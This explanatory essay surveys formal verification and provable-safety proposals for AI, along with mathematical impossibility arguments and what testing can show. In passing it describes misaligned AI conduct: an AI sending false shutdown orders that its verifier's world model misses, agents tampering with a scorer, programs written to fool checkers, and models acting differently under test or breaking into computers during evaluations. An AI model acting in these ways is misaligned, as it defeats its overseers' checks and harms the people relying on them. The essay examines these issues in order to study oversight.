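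Writing the specification is also difficult. "Never give harmful advice" is easy to say, but whether advice does harm depends on many facts about who follows it and how. Developers could use a measurable substitute, but a capable system may find ways to satisfy it and still do harm, much as the fake programs passed their tests. Developers could instead forbid advice that the AI believes is harmful, but this only helps if someone can reliably read its beliefs. Dalrymple and colleagues also want specifications that a system can satisfy completely, so that it gains nothing from further optimization.

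They accept that the world model will sometimes be wrong, and give a simple way to allow for this. If the chance of a model error is at most ε at each step, a specification proved for n steps holds in the real world with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error chance of one in a million per step, this lower bound after a year is 99.1% for a system that acts once an hour and practically zero for one that acts once a second.

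For this reason, the design also includes a monitor that checks for signs that the model is wrong, and a simpler backup system that can take over. The backup is needed because switching the AI off isn't always safe, for instance when it is driving a car. Developers can also limit the guarantee to a short period and require a new proof before the system continues.

The AI that does the work can remain a black box, because the verifier checks the AI's proposals without using its reasons for them. In principle, people could get useful work out of a system whose goals they didn't trust.

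### A proof about a power grid

Suppose an AI keeps a power grid running by managing its spare power stations. In the world model, the grid has a 1 in 11 chance each hour of losing a spare station, and otherwise the AI adds one. The grid starts with four spares, and a blackout happens if the number reaches zero. Under the specification, the chance of a blackout ever happening must be at most 1 in 10,000.

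The verifier can't examine every possible future, because there are infinitely many. Instead, it uses a danger score for each state of the grid:

| Spare stations | Danger score |
|---|---|
| 0 (blackout) | 1 |
| 1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.001 |
| 4 (start) | 0.0001 |
| 5 | 0.00001 |

The score continues to shrink tenfold with each further station. It is never negative, and it is at least 1 in every blackout state. The verifier also has to check that the score never rises on average from one hour to the next. With four spare stations, the average score an hour later is:

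(10/11 × 0.00001) + (1/11 × 0.001) = 0.0001

This equals the current score, and the same arithmetic works for any other number of stations. Mathematicians call a quantity that never rises on average a supermartingale.

These three facts prove the specification. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues explain this kind of reasoning by comparing the quantity to a share price. If an investor buys a share for 0.0001 and sells it if the price ever reaches 1, they get back at least p on average, where p is the chance that the price ever reaches 1. But the price never rises on average, so the investor can't expect to get back more than 0.0001. Therefore p, the chance of ever reaching a blackout, is at most 0.0001.

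The verifier checked only one hour ahead, but the result covers the whole future. The verifier can also block actions. If the AI proposes closing one of the four spare stations, the score will certainly rise from 0.0001 to 0.001, so the verifier rejects the proposal whether the AI was trying to save money or cause a blackout.

A real grid can't keep adding stations forever. If this one had room for only ten, the score would rise very slightly on average whenever the reserve was full. Over a year of hourly steps, this would add less than one in a million to the bound. Over unlimited time, the bound would become useless, because a grid with a fixed number of stations will eventually lose them all by chance. Practical guarantees therefore usually cover a fixed period.

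But the model assumes that stations fail one at a time. Suppose a severe solar storm can disable all of them at once, and the chance of such a storm is 1% a year. The real risk of a blackout in the first year is then about a hundred times the proven limit. The proof contains no mistake, so checking it again won't reveal the problem. Engineers have to think of the storm before they can add it to the model. Once they add it, the verifier can no longer prove 0.0001, but it can prove a correct limit close to 1% a year.

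Unlike a storm, a misaligned AI might deliberately act in ways the model doesn't cover. Suppose the AI can also send messages, and it emails the engineers at every station with false orders to shut down. The model doesn't include engineers, so it predicts that the email will have no effect, and the verifier approves it. The grid's owners could prevent this by letting the AI send only switching commands. Such tight limits make a guarantee easier to obtain, but companies want AI that can do a lot.

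### The case for proof

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, make the boldest case for this kind of work. They argue that proof is the one form of control that doesn't weaken as AI gets smarter, since no system, however intelligent, can prove something false or do what is provably impossible. Proofs are hard to find but easy to check, and one checker that can handle practically all of mathematics has only 300 lines of code. People could therefore let an AI they don't trust write a program and a proof that the program is safe, as long as they trust the checker.

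They also argue that nothing short of proof is enough. A computer has a finite number of states, so if no proof of a safety property exists, there must be some way to violate it, and a powerful hostile AI may find that way. This is correct for the computer itself. But the proof that a system is safe can be too long for anyone to find, and a flaw can be too hard for any attacker to find. The argument shows that proof is the best protection against a very capable attacker, but not that it is the only useful one.

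Tegmark and Omohundro want infrastructure throughout society to require safety proofs. If terrorists use AI to design a virus, the DNA-making machine should reject any sequence that lacks a safety proof. The chips should not run the AI program, and the terrorists' drones should not fly. This would restrain disobedient AI systems and also obedient ones with malicious users, which alignment alone would not do.

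They expect the final systems to be ordinary code, because neural networks are too messy to verify. Other AI systems would write this code after working out what a neural network has learned. In a talk called *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a toy network that had learned to add numbers. An automated method turned it into a short program, and his team proved that the program adds any numbers correctly, including ones that weren't in the training data. A language model is vastly more complicated than this network. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular software-testing tool, argues in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that even a small model with a few billion parameters is far too large for verification tools. He also doubts that human-readable code can match machine learning at what machine learning does best.

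Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, proposes keeping the neural networks and making them cautious. Bengio and colleagues compare the method to a committee whose members hold different theories of the world. One theory is right, but nobody knows which. Suppose ten theories fit the evidence equally well, and nine put the risk of an action at 0.1% while the tenth puts it at 50%. The only safe upper limit is 50%, rather than the average of about 5%, because the tenth theory might be true.

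In practice, some theories fit the evidence much better than others, and the guardrail can ignore those with too little support. Bengio and colleagues prove how low that support must be for a theory to be safely ignored. Suppose the AI initially gave the true theory a one in a million chance. To be 99% sure of never dropping it, the guardrail has to keep every theory with at least about a hundred-millionth as much support as all the better-supported ones combined. With so many theories kept, almost any action will probably be dangerous according to at least one of them.

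This problem appeared in a small experiment. A simulated agent chose among ten actions for up to 25 rounds and earned rewards, but too large a reward caused an explosion. There were 1,024 possible theories about the rewards. The most cautious guardrails prevented nearly all explosions by rejecting almost every action, so the agent earned very little. Looser guardrails allowed frequent explosions. Intermediate guardrails did about as well as averaging the theories, which comes with no such guarantee.

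The proof also assumes that the true theory is on the list, and evidence can't always identify it. While the instruments that record harm are working, the theories "this causes harm" and "this causes a record of harm" make the same predictions. Their predictions differ only when someone tampers with the instruments, as the agents in the Hugging Face break-in hoped to do with their scorer. Bengio and colleagues suggest keeping both theories and treating tampering as harmful, so that the guardrail blocks the first attempt.

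*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) extends the proposal to a "Scientist AI", which would explain the world without acting in it. It would consider every plausible theory and every plausible interpretation of an instruction before estimating the risk. This is a sensible way to handle vague words such as "harm", but the system would still need a good world model. *AI and World Models* (2026) points out that any proof of safety depends on one.

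### Dickson's objections and the replies

Andrew Dickson's 2024 essay *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* argues that supporters of these ideas expect far too much from mathematics. His main objection is that proofs apply to symbols rather than to the physical world. Engineers used a verification tool on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. The tool guaranteed that bugs in the code wouldn't make the software fail, but the landing could still have failed because of the parachute, dust or a faulty transistor. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounted for roughly 20% of the failure risk. Perfect software would therefore cut the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

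Dickson adds that the threats people worry about most are the hardest to model. To prove that a new DNA sequence is harmless, someone would have to predict what it does inside a human body over several years. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single, very simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, which are more complicated. Simulating a body also requires data on its starting condition. Google's scientists had mapped only about a millionth of a human brain, which took years and produced 1.4 petabytes of data.

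Even a correct proof about a machine's design might not apply to the physical machine, which could have a manufacturing defect or a secret back door. Checking for these would take continuous inspections, which someone using an AI over the internet can't do.

A critical reply on the Alignment Forum accused Dickson of attacking an exaggerated version of the proposals. Dalrymple and colleagues suggested DNA machines that can't make *certain* pathogens, which requires a list of sequences but doesn't require simulating bodies. This defends their paper well, but it doesn't defend Tegmark and Omohundro, who did write that biochemical AI should produce only designs that are provably safe for humans. The narrower guarantee is also much less useful against a superintelligence, which could design a pathogen that isn't on the list.

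Omohundro answered Dickson in the comments on LessWrong's copy of *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*. He said that physicists already have complete laws for everything in ordinary human experience, and that engineers can design new systems to be easy to verify, so they needn't verify every possible one. Other readers doubted that the laws help much. One argued that someone who knew quantum theory but had never seen ice couldn't work out how water freezes. Dalrymple and colleagues similarly concede that even someone with perfect physics would need facts about human cells to know whether a molecule is poisonous.

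Another commenter distinguished proving that a program is secure from proving that it is harmless. A programmer can prove that a program will do what it should, whatever input it receives. It is harder to prove that the program will never send a series of innocent-looking requests that happens to crash a database elsewhere on the internet. That proof would have to cover the unknown bugs in everyone else's software, and one that also covered biology would be much harder still.

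Omohundro replied that his aim is to protect infrastructure against AI attacks, which needs only the first kind of proof. Someone asked about an AI that builds its own infrastructure in a hidden place. He agreed this problem is potentially huge and said his final design requires all AI systems to run on one proven infrastructure. He expects the greatest danger to come before that infrastructure exists.

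Dalrymple and colleagues have a more general answer to the claim that the world is too complicated. Every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit, so people can challenge them. Hatfield-Dodds thinks this leaves the problem unsolved, since developers must then convince everyone that the model is accurate. He would rather they spent the time listing what could go wrong. Explicit assumptions are easier to correct than hidden ones, but a bound of one in a million means little if there is a 5% chance that the model omits something important.

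They also argue that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, an accurate model of the world must be possible. That may be true, but the verifier's model has to cover every plan an attacker might try, while the attacker only needs to understand the world well enough for one plan to work. People would also need the verifier's model before they could safely use an AI capable of building it.

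### How ARIA's programme changed course

The largest funded attempt to put these ideas into practice is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme run by ARIA, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. David Dalrymple led it at first, and Nora Ammann, another contributor to *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, now leads it. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. That demonstration was meant to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that checks what it proposes, like the verifier in the grid example.

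In ARIA's November 2025 interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, Dalrymple explained why he had cancelled a competition to fund a specialist machine-learning team. Every leading model of the past twelve months had been more capable than he expected, so he thought ordinary AI companies would soon produce most of the skills he needed. He also thought it more likely than not that no applicant would win. The programme moved the competition's £18 million to tools for writing and checking proofs.

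ARIA later dropped the planned second round of projects on physical systems. Its *Safeguarded AI* page says they were meant to demonstrate a safer alternative to giving people general access to a chatbot. The plan had assumed that high-risk AI might not become openly available, but fast progress had proved this false. In the revised plan of May 2026, Ammann adds that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity, where it has given eight projects £22 million.

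Dalrymple's favourite candidate for a first success was a proven firewall to protect power grids, water systems and air traffic control, which increasingly connect over the internet. This would be a component proof. The firewall could stop an AI from breaking in through a software bug, but not from using a password somebody had given it.

Ammann still hopes to extend the work to energy grids, supply chains and medical devices later. The programme also still funds research on danger scores like the one in the grid example, including scores that neural networks learn. So the change doesn't show that risk bounds for such systems are impossible. ARIA changed course because AI was advancing faster than it had planned for and governments seemed unlikely to agree in time. Both are serious problems for anyone hoping for a guarantee before superintelligence arrives.

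### What AI-written proofs change

In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro divided the work into four steps: discovering how to do a task, specifying what the program must do, writing the program, and proving that it meets the specification. They called the last two "the two really hard steps" and wanted humans to write the specification with help from AI.

Proving things has since become much easier. On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the theorem that the fictional Sable kept secret. The proof, which he found with Anthropic's Claude, was 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The next day, the people who maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof as correct, according to the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

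People trusted the Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis before anyone had understood all of it. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) describes his own check of all 175,187 files, including one with a second, independently written checker. His 265-page guide for human readers was still a draft and left thirteen of the necessary statements unproved. Tegmark and Omohundro hoped safety proofs would work this way, with an AI producing a proof too long for people to follow and a small, trusted program confirming it.

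The length of a proof is no longer the main obstacle to a guarantee. AI can't prove that a system has a safety property it lacks, and many trained networks probably lack the properties people want. But if a system is safe and someone has stated precisely what that means, the difficulty of finding a proof is now much less likely to prevent a guarantee.

The Lean community checked that the formal statement of the hypothesis was right, that the files compiled, that they proved that exact statement, and that every step was valid. Computers did most of the checking for the last three. The first depended on experts in Lean and number theory, who had examined the statement carefully. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025), published more than a year before the proof, included a formal version of the hypothesis, and mathematicians already agreed on what the hypothesis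 meant. If the formal statement had been subtly wrong, the computers would still have certified a proof of the wrong theorem.

Nobody has defined "harm" as precisely as mathematicians have stated the Riemann hypothesis. Extinction is easier to define, but a specification that forbids only extinction would permit an AI to take permanent control of humanity, or to kill nearly everyone. Proving that an AI meets even that specification would require a model of everything the AI could do that might lead to the last person's death. The Riemann hypothesis requires no model of the world, because physical events don't affect prime numbers.

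Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI could also help with specifications by proposing them, criticising them, and looking for cases where two versions disagree, so that people can decide which they meant. Dalrymple adds that proofs are harder to cheat than tests. A program that merely prints the expected answers can pass ten tests, but nobody can prove that it works for every input. Cheating would have to involve the specification, for example by quietly weakening what the program has to do. Ammann therefore expects trust to depend more and more on the specifications and assumptions, and wants tools that help people find hidden mistakes in them.

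Building the world model is harder to delegate to an AI. In *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, Delgrange (2026) explains that the methods with the firmest guarantees need an explicit, finite model, which makes them impractical in open-ended surroundings. He proposes that an AI learn its own model and keep track of where it is reliable. In his example, a warehouse robot's model predicts that a shortcut is safe, but the robot has rarely been there and hasn't seen the forklifts that use it. The verifier should mark the route as uncertified until the robot knows more. This could work when the robot can tell that it lacks experience, but not when a danger looks just like situations it already knows.

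Letting an untrusted AI write the world model is also much riskier than letting it write the proof. The checker will find any false step in a proof. But if the AI leaves the engineers and their email out of a model of the power grid, every later step can be valid, and no checker will detect the omission.

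## What mathematics rules out, and what it does not

Mathematicians proved in the 1930s that no computer can answer certain questions, and a verifier can face such questions even with a perfect specification and world model. Some writers conclude that nobody can ever make a powerful AI safe. Most of the theorems they use are correct, but those theorems are far from enough to prove that conclusion.

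### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

The oldest of these results concerns the halting problem, the problem of telling whether a program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved that no single method gives the right answer for every program. Suppose someone had a checker that was always right. A programmer could then write a program that runs the checker on its own code, stops if the checker predicts that it will run forever, and runs forever if the checker predicts that it will stop. The checker is wrong about this program either way, so no such checker can exist.

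A perfect safety checker would have to be able to tell whether any given program eventually stops, which is impossible. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, explains why with a two-line program. The first line runs some other, harmless program, and the second does something forbidden. The computer reaches the second line only if the other program stops, so a checker that could always tell whether a program ever does something forbidden could also tell whether the other program stops.

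*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives a more concrete example. Goldbach's conjecture, still unproved in November 2026, is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A program could check 4, 6, 8 and so on, and open a safe if it finds one that isn't such a sum. The program is short and easy to read, but it keeps the safe shut forever only if the conjecture is true. It would pass any ordinary test, because there is no counterexample below 4 × 10¹⁸.

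In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice extended Turing's result to any property of programs' behaviour that some programs have and others lack. No algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it has such a property. Rice's theorem applies to behaviour, which safety depends on, but not to a program's text or structure. For example, *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) points out that a computer can easily check whether a machine's description has at most 100 states.

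*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) applies the theorem to AI. To avoid defining good behaviour, it assumes a "judge", a program that approves or rejects any output. It shows that no verifier can tell, for every possible AI, whether the judge would approve all of that AI's outputs.

They don't conclude that alignment is impossible. They want developers to build AI systems from parts with proven properties, instead of training a system first and trying to verify it afterwards. In their simplest design, the judge sits inside the system and replaces any output it rejects with a harmless stock answer. The result always satisfies the judge, provided the model always finishes running. An agent that runs in a loop might never finish, so they would limit its number of steps.

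Melo and colleagues go too far when they say that guaranteed stopping makes a system's other properties checkable. A program that takes an even number greater than 2 and searches for two primes that add up to it will always stop, but whether it succeeds for every such number is Goldbach's conjecture, which remains unproven. Their examples avoid this problem because the inputs have a fixed size, and the built-in judge avoids it because it checks one output at a time. They acknowledge that the judge itself is the hard part.

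### Proving one program safe

Popular accounts often leave out the words "for every program". ScienceBlog, for instance, reported on a newer proof that uses the halting problem and suggested that, if the proof is right, alignment may be impossible in principle.

But developers only need a proof about the program they plan to run, not a method that works for every program. CSER gives the example of a plainly harmless program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops. Similarly, no method can prove or refute every mathematical statement, yet people can prove Pythagoras' theorem.

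The proven operating-system core seL4 shows that this works for useful software too. According to Trustworthy Systems, the group behind it, seL4 has about 8,700 lines of C code. Lin's summary of the original project puts the verification at about 11 person-years and the proof at about 200,000 lines, or about 23 lines of proof per line of code. The proof assumes that some things work correctly, including the boot code and the hardware, and seL4's website lists these assumptions. Rice's theorem did not prevent the proof because the engineers had to understand only one program, which they had designed with verification in mind.

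Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this reply in the paper CSER was answering. They assumed that a superintelligence could run any program as part of its work, so proving the AI safe would mean proving every program safe. CSER answered that engineers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs. That restriction would make today's AI agents much less useful, since they constantly write and run new code.

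A gatekeeper that runs only the programs it can prove safe would be less restrictive. Pérez-Acle shows that the theorems allow a gatekeeper to refuse every unsafe program if it also refuses some safe ones. They rule out a gatekeeper that refuses every unsafe program and accepts every safe one. eBPF, a system for adding small programs to an operating system's core, already works by refusing programs it can't prove safe.

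A rule that never accepts an unsafe program is less useful because it also rejects safe ones. Pérez-Acle tested a very crude rule on small model programs, accepting only those that contained no forbidden operation anywhere. It accepted 71.9% of the safe programs with three states but only 47.3% of those with five. A cleverer rule could accept more, but any rule of this kind will still reject infinitely many safe programs.

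Programs that are hard to judge seem to be rare unless someone writes them on purpose. In one experiment with 2.2 million random programs, about 1.6% of those that could be classified were unsafe, and watching for 128 steps caught all of them. But when programs were written to defeat a specific checker, each one fooled it unless the checker simulated the program for the full time allowed. A misaligned AI might write such programs deliberately. They would fool a checker that has to give a verdict on every program, but a checker that requires a proof of safety would reject them.

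In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), Yampolskiy accepted that people could in theory choose a program suitable for proof, but he doubted that they would. He wrote that few AI researchers work on safety and that many pursue methods such as simulated evolution, which don't produce programs designed for checking. This is a reasonable forecast, and developers have built today's leading systems by training huge networks that nobody designed for proof.

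However, it is a forecast about developers and doesn't follow from Rice's theorem. In discussions of the theorem, "arbitrary" means that one method has to work for every possible program, not that the program is messy. A trained network is very messy, but it is one particular program, and the theorem leaves open whether someone can prove that it is safe.

### Why finite machines are still hard to check

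Turing's proof concerns machines with unlimited memory, which no real computer has. A computer with m bits of memory can be in at most 2ᵐ states. If it runs for more than 2ᵐ steps without new input, it must have returned to an earlier state, and it will repeat the same steps forever. So in principle, someone can find out everything it will ever do by running it for long enough.

In practice this takes far too long. A memory of only 300 bits has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Trying every input would also take far too long, since there are about 2 × 10⁹⁶ possible 40-character messages at eight bits per character.

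No shortcut works for every program either. Pérez-Acle proves that, for programs with a time limit, any checker that is always right must run for roughly the whole limit on some of them. The proof again uses a program that runs the checker on itself and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. If the checker answers early, the program still has time to do this, so the answer is wrong.

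Similar results exist for neural networks. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, cites a proof that checking even simple properties of a common kind of network is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case. He adds that such results describe the worst case and don't make every restricted system hard to check.

A proof can cover every case without checking each one. For example, we can prove that a program that doubles whole numbers always gives an even result without testing any numbers. This proof works because the program has a simple structure, and engineers can design programs to have that kind of structure. Nobody knows whether a large trained network has any structure that would allow a manageable proof of the safety properties people care about.

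### Yampolskiy's claim that control is impossible

*Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) collects more than forty results from mathematics, physics, economics and AI research. It concludes that nobody can have a 100% guarantee of safety, because deduction has limits and because people don't know the basic laws of physics with certainty. The point about physics is right for any claim about what an AI will cause. The point about deduction is too broad if it means that nobody can prove anything about a particular program. The survey also says that "probabilistic guarantees are attainable", which leaves room for the kind of risk bound that the guaranteed-safe design is meant to provide.

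Yampolskiy's wider claim is that humanity can't both benefit from an intelligence superior to its own and remain safely in control of it. The survey lists a proof of this claim but notes that it holds only "under degenerate conditions". The proof concerns explicit control, in which an AI carries out every order literally. It relies on orders that refer to themselves, such as "disobey this order", which nothing can obey.

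This proof shows that perfect literal obedience is impossible, but people don't need it. An employee who can't follow a paradoxical order isn't out of control. Brcic and Yampolskiy point out that the proof applies equally to humans, and even to a person's control over themselves. It doesn't cover an AI that uses common sense or tries to work out what people meant, and Brcic and Yampolskiy call for more research on those kinds of control.

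Yampolskiy could still be right that people will lose control of a superintelligence. It might deceive them, or they might become too dependent on it to switch it off. These arguments are about what would probably happen, and a paradox about orders does not support them.

### Yao's "Alignment Trap"

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) argues that safe machine learning involves a logical contradiction. Developers use machine learning because they can't write down all the rules of good behaviour. According to Yao, they would need examples covering every case to teach a network those rules, and they could produce those examples only if they already had the rules.

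The same reasoning would prove that no network can learn English grammar, since nobody has a complete list of its rules. Yet language models learned it from examples. Networks can therefore learn rules that nobody has listed. This doesn't prove that they can learn safety well enough, because a catastrophe matters far more than a grammatical mistake.

Yao then offers several mathematical arguments. The most striking is that safe networks have "measure zero", meaning that they take up no volume among all possible networks. Yao treats each of a network's adjustable numbers as a coordinate, so every possible network is a point in a space with an enormous number of dimensions. If the safe points take up no volume, a network chosen at random will almost certainly be unsafe, just as a dart thrown at random at a square will almost certainly miss a line drawn on it.

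The proof contains a mistake. Yao assumes that a network's safety margin changes without jumps as its numbers change. Suppose the required margin is 1 and some network has a margin of 3. Small enough changes to its numbers will then leave the margin above 1, so this network is surrounded by a region of safe networks that has volume. Yao points out that some change would push the margin below 1, but the proof needs arbitrarily small changes to be able to do this.

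Yao's simulation doesn't fit the theorem either. Of 50,000 simple policies chosen at random, 0.372%, or about one in 270, met the safety threshold of a 1% chance of harm. Safe policies were rare in this simulation, but they clearly took up a nonzero volume.

A related theorem is that training will never reach the safe networks. Yao assumes as an axiom that the set of safe networks is extremely thin, so the theorem can't be evidence that it is. Yao also assumes that training follows a path with no tendency to head towards such a set. But training moves networks towards whatever scores well, and it can reach a thin set that way, just as a marble in a bowl settles at the lowest point even though a single point has no volume. Reaching a safe network therefore depends mainly on whether developers can score safety correctly, which can't be determined from how thin the set is.

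Yao's argument about how long checking takes starts from a better theorem. For any logical formula with m yes-or-no variables, one can build a system that misbehaves exactly when the formula is false. Proving that the system never misbehaves then requires proving that the formula is true for all 2ᵐ combinations of its variables' values. Nobody knows a way to do this quickly for every formula.

However, the theorem covers only error rates below 2⁻ᵐ. Yao's standard of at most one error in a billion is below 2⁻ᵐ only when m is 29 or less. With 29 variables there are about 537 million combinations, few enough for a computer to try them all. For larger systems, the theorem doesn't apply to the one-in-a-billion standard. Yao concludes the opposite, that this standard becomes impossible to check once a system is complex enough.

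Yao has good reason to want such a strict standard. At an error rate of one in a billion, a system that makes 1,000 decisions a second would still make about 31 errors a year, and each might be a catastrophe. Yao is also right to worry about the worst case, because a capable AI may search for the rare situations where its safeguards fail. But the theorem is about the hardest systems to check, and developers can choose to build one that is easier to check, if it performs well enough.

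The paper is inconsistent about what its results prove. It opens by calling perfect safety through machine learning "logically impossible", but later describes its results as "not a declaration of impossibility". There, Yao gives developers three options: limit what their systems can do, accept a risk that nobody can verify, or find new methods. This later conclusion is much more reasonable, though the measure-zero argument doesn't support it.

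### The Kolmogorov-complexity result

Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, argues that some safe behaviour contains too much information for any fixed verifier to certify. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of digits is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A million zeros have low complexity, because a very short program can print them. A million random coin flips almost certainly have high complexity, because no description of them is much shorter than the full list.

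The mathematician Gregory Chaitin showed in the 1970s that any fixed system of proof has a limit beyond which it can't prove that a particular string is complex. A string's complexity is the length of the shortest program that prints it. Suppose a system could prove that some string has a complexity of more than a million bits. Someone could then write a program that searches through all the system's proofs until it finds one of this kind, and prints the string. If that program is only 10,000 bits long, its existence contradicts the proof that printing the string takes more than a million bits.

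Hasan represents each AI action as a string that records the situation, the system's response and the policy it is supposed to follow. He proves that when n is above some limit, no fixed verifier can prove the combined statement "this action follows the policy and has a complexity greater than n". The theorem is correct, but it holds because the verifier cannot prove the claim about complexity. The verifier may still easily prove that the action follows the policy.

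Hasan nevertheless concludes that no verifier can certify all the safe actions above a given complexity, but this doesn't follow. Suppose the policy is that a binary string must begin with 0. Half of all strings follow it, including extremely complex ones, and a verifier can check any of them by reading one digit.

Hasan recommends that AI systems attach a separate proof of safety to each action. This is sensible, but it is hard to reconcile with his conclusion. If a verifier couldn't certify an action, there would be no proof to attach that the verifier would accept.

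Pérez-Acle proves a sounder result of a similar kind. He describes a program that searches for a proof of its own safety and, if it finds one, does harm by opening the safe. A verifier that never makes mistakes can't certify this program, because the program would then do harm. The program therefore searches forever and stays harmless, but the verifier can't approve it. Every reliable verifier fails to certify some harmless program like this. But nobody needs to run such a program, and a developer who wants a certificate can choose a different program.

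### Human values resist exact statement

All of these theorems assume a definition of good behaviour. People don't agree on one, and no mathematical result can determine which they should choose.

Großmann separates several difficulties. People disagree about what AI should aim for, and it is hard to find out what they really want. Their values also change, and AI may help to change them. For instance, if millions of people talk to AI systems every day, they may gradually accept AI making more decisions. A system could then seem better aligned simply because it had changed the people who judge it.

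Even small parts of the problem require value judgements. Großmann describes an attempt to remove gender stereotypes from a language system. The researchers removed the link between "receptionist" and "female" but kept the one between "queen" and "female". Most people would probably agree with both decisions, but the researchers had no formula for deciding which links were harmful.

Combining people's preferences is difficult too. Suppose Ann ranks three policies A, B, C, while Ben ranks them B, C, A and Cal ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so each policy loses a majority vote to another. Brcic and Yampolskiy include Arrow's impossibility theorem, which generalises this problem by showing that no method of combining rankings can meet a short list of reasonable conditions in every case.

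We also can't determine what people want just by watching what they do. A man who loses at chess may be trying to win and playing badly, or he may be losing on purpose. The survey cites a proof that observers can't separate people's preferences from their mistakes without further assumptions, even if the observers always choose the simplest explanation.

Some philosophers suggest aligning AI with principles that come out of a fair process, so that nobody has to find the one correct set of values. Großmann thinks this is more plausible but says people would then have to define a fair process. He is right, though societies already make laws under this kind of disagreement and can change them later. Brcic and Yampolskiy similarly want safe systems to keep taking input from people and leave them a way to undo decisions.

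Disagreement about values is a much bigger obstacle to full alignment than to preventing extinction. People who disagree about almost everything else can agree that an AI shouldn't kill everyone. Permanent disempowerment is harder to specify. If people choose to follow an AI's advice on every important question, some would say they have lost control of the future, and others would say they are using that control wisely.

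### Three claims that people confuse

A great deal of the argument about impossibility comes from treating three different claims as one.

The weakest claim is that there is no universal guarantee, meaning no method can correctly sort every possible AI into safe and unsafe. Results by Turing and Rice establish this. Developers therefore can't build whatever they like and rely on a perfect checker to determine whether it is safe.

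A stronger claim, that nobody can guarantee the safety of systems trained as today's are, is true at present, although no theorem proves it. Nobody has the specification or the world model needed to prove that a leading AI model will avoid causing a catastrophe. Better methods might change this, or developers might get a useful guarantee by putting a trained network behind a gatekeeper. Großmann's argument is mostly about guarantees in open-ended conditions, although his title suggests that alignment itself is impossible. He accepts that developers can achieve narrow, well-specified goals under restricted conditions.

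The strongest claim is that no powerful AI can be safe. This doesn't follow from the other two, because a system can be safe even if nobody can prove it. If Goldbach's conjecture is true, a program that searches for a counterexample is safe, although no one can certify it today. Similarly, a superintelligence might never harm anyone, even if its developers could not be sure of that in advance.

The failure of the impossibility arguments doesn't prove that safe superintelligence is possible. The essay *The Control Problem* warns against relying on researchers who say that alignment is "possible in principle" without a formal argument. That is fair, since nobody has such an argument for a superintelligence acting freely in the world. But Rice's theorem can't support the claim that extinction is nearly certain, because it doesn't give the probability that any particular AI will be dangerous.

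## What testing and safety cases can show without a guarantee

No developer can prove that a leading AI model won't cause a catastrophe, so companies rely on weaker evidence when they decide what to release. They put a model through thousands of tests, try to fix the faults they find, and add safeguards in case they missed some. Makers of aircraft and medicines do much the same, often with excellent results. But unlike an aircraft, an AI model can detect that it is being tested, so it may behave differently in tests than in use.

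### What a clean test record proves

Suppose a system fails each task with probability p, independently of the other tasks. The chance that it completes n tasks without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. When n is large, this chance is about 5% if p is 3/n, and lower if p is higher. Testers who see no failures in n tasks can therefore say with 95% confidence that p is below about 3/n. Showing that the failure rate is below about 1% takes 300 tasks without a failure, and showing that it is below one in a million takes about three million. If the system fails once, testers need about 4.7 million tasks in total to show that the rate is below one in a million.

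A system that does millions of tasks a day may need an even stricter bound. Three million trials are feasible, though, since a large AI company handles that many short conversations in less than a day. Long tasks are harder to test in such numbers, and they give an agent more chances to do damage. The bigger problem is that the bound holds only if the trials resemble real use and the system behaves the same way when someone is testing it, and neither is a safe assumption for AI.

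A trial is weak evidence of safety if the model had no opportunity to do harm. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into other organisations' computers during cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them online. The company eventually searched about 481 million transcripts and found four such incidents, or one in 120 million. This rate doesn't measure how often the models break into computers when they can, because in most of the transcripts they probably couldn't. The first stage of the search flagged only 9.2 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and all four incidents came from tests that a single outside partner had built.

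Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and turn on their full pollution controls only then. On the road, some produced up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Repeating the laboratory test would not have revealed this. Volkswagen's engineers programmed the behaviour on purpose, but an AI could learn something similar in training if misbehaviour lowers its score only in situations that look like tests.

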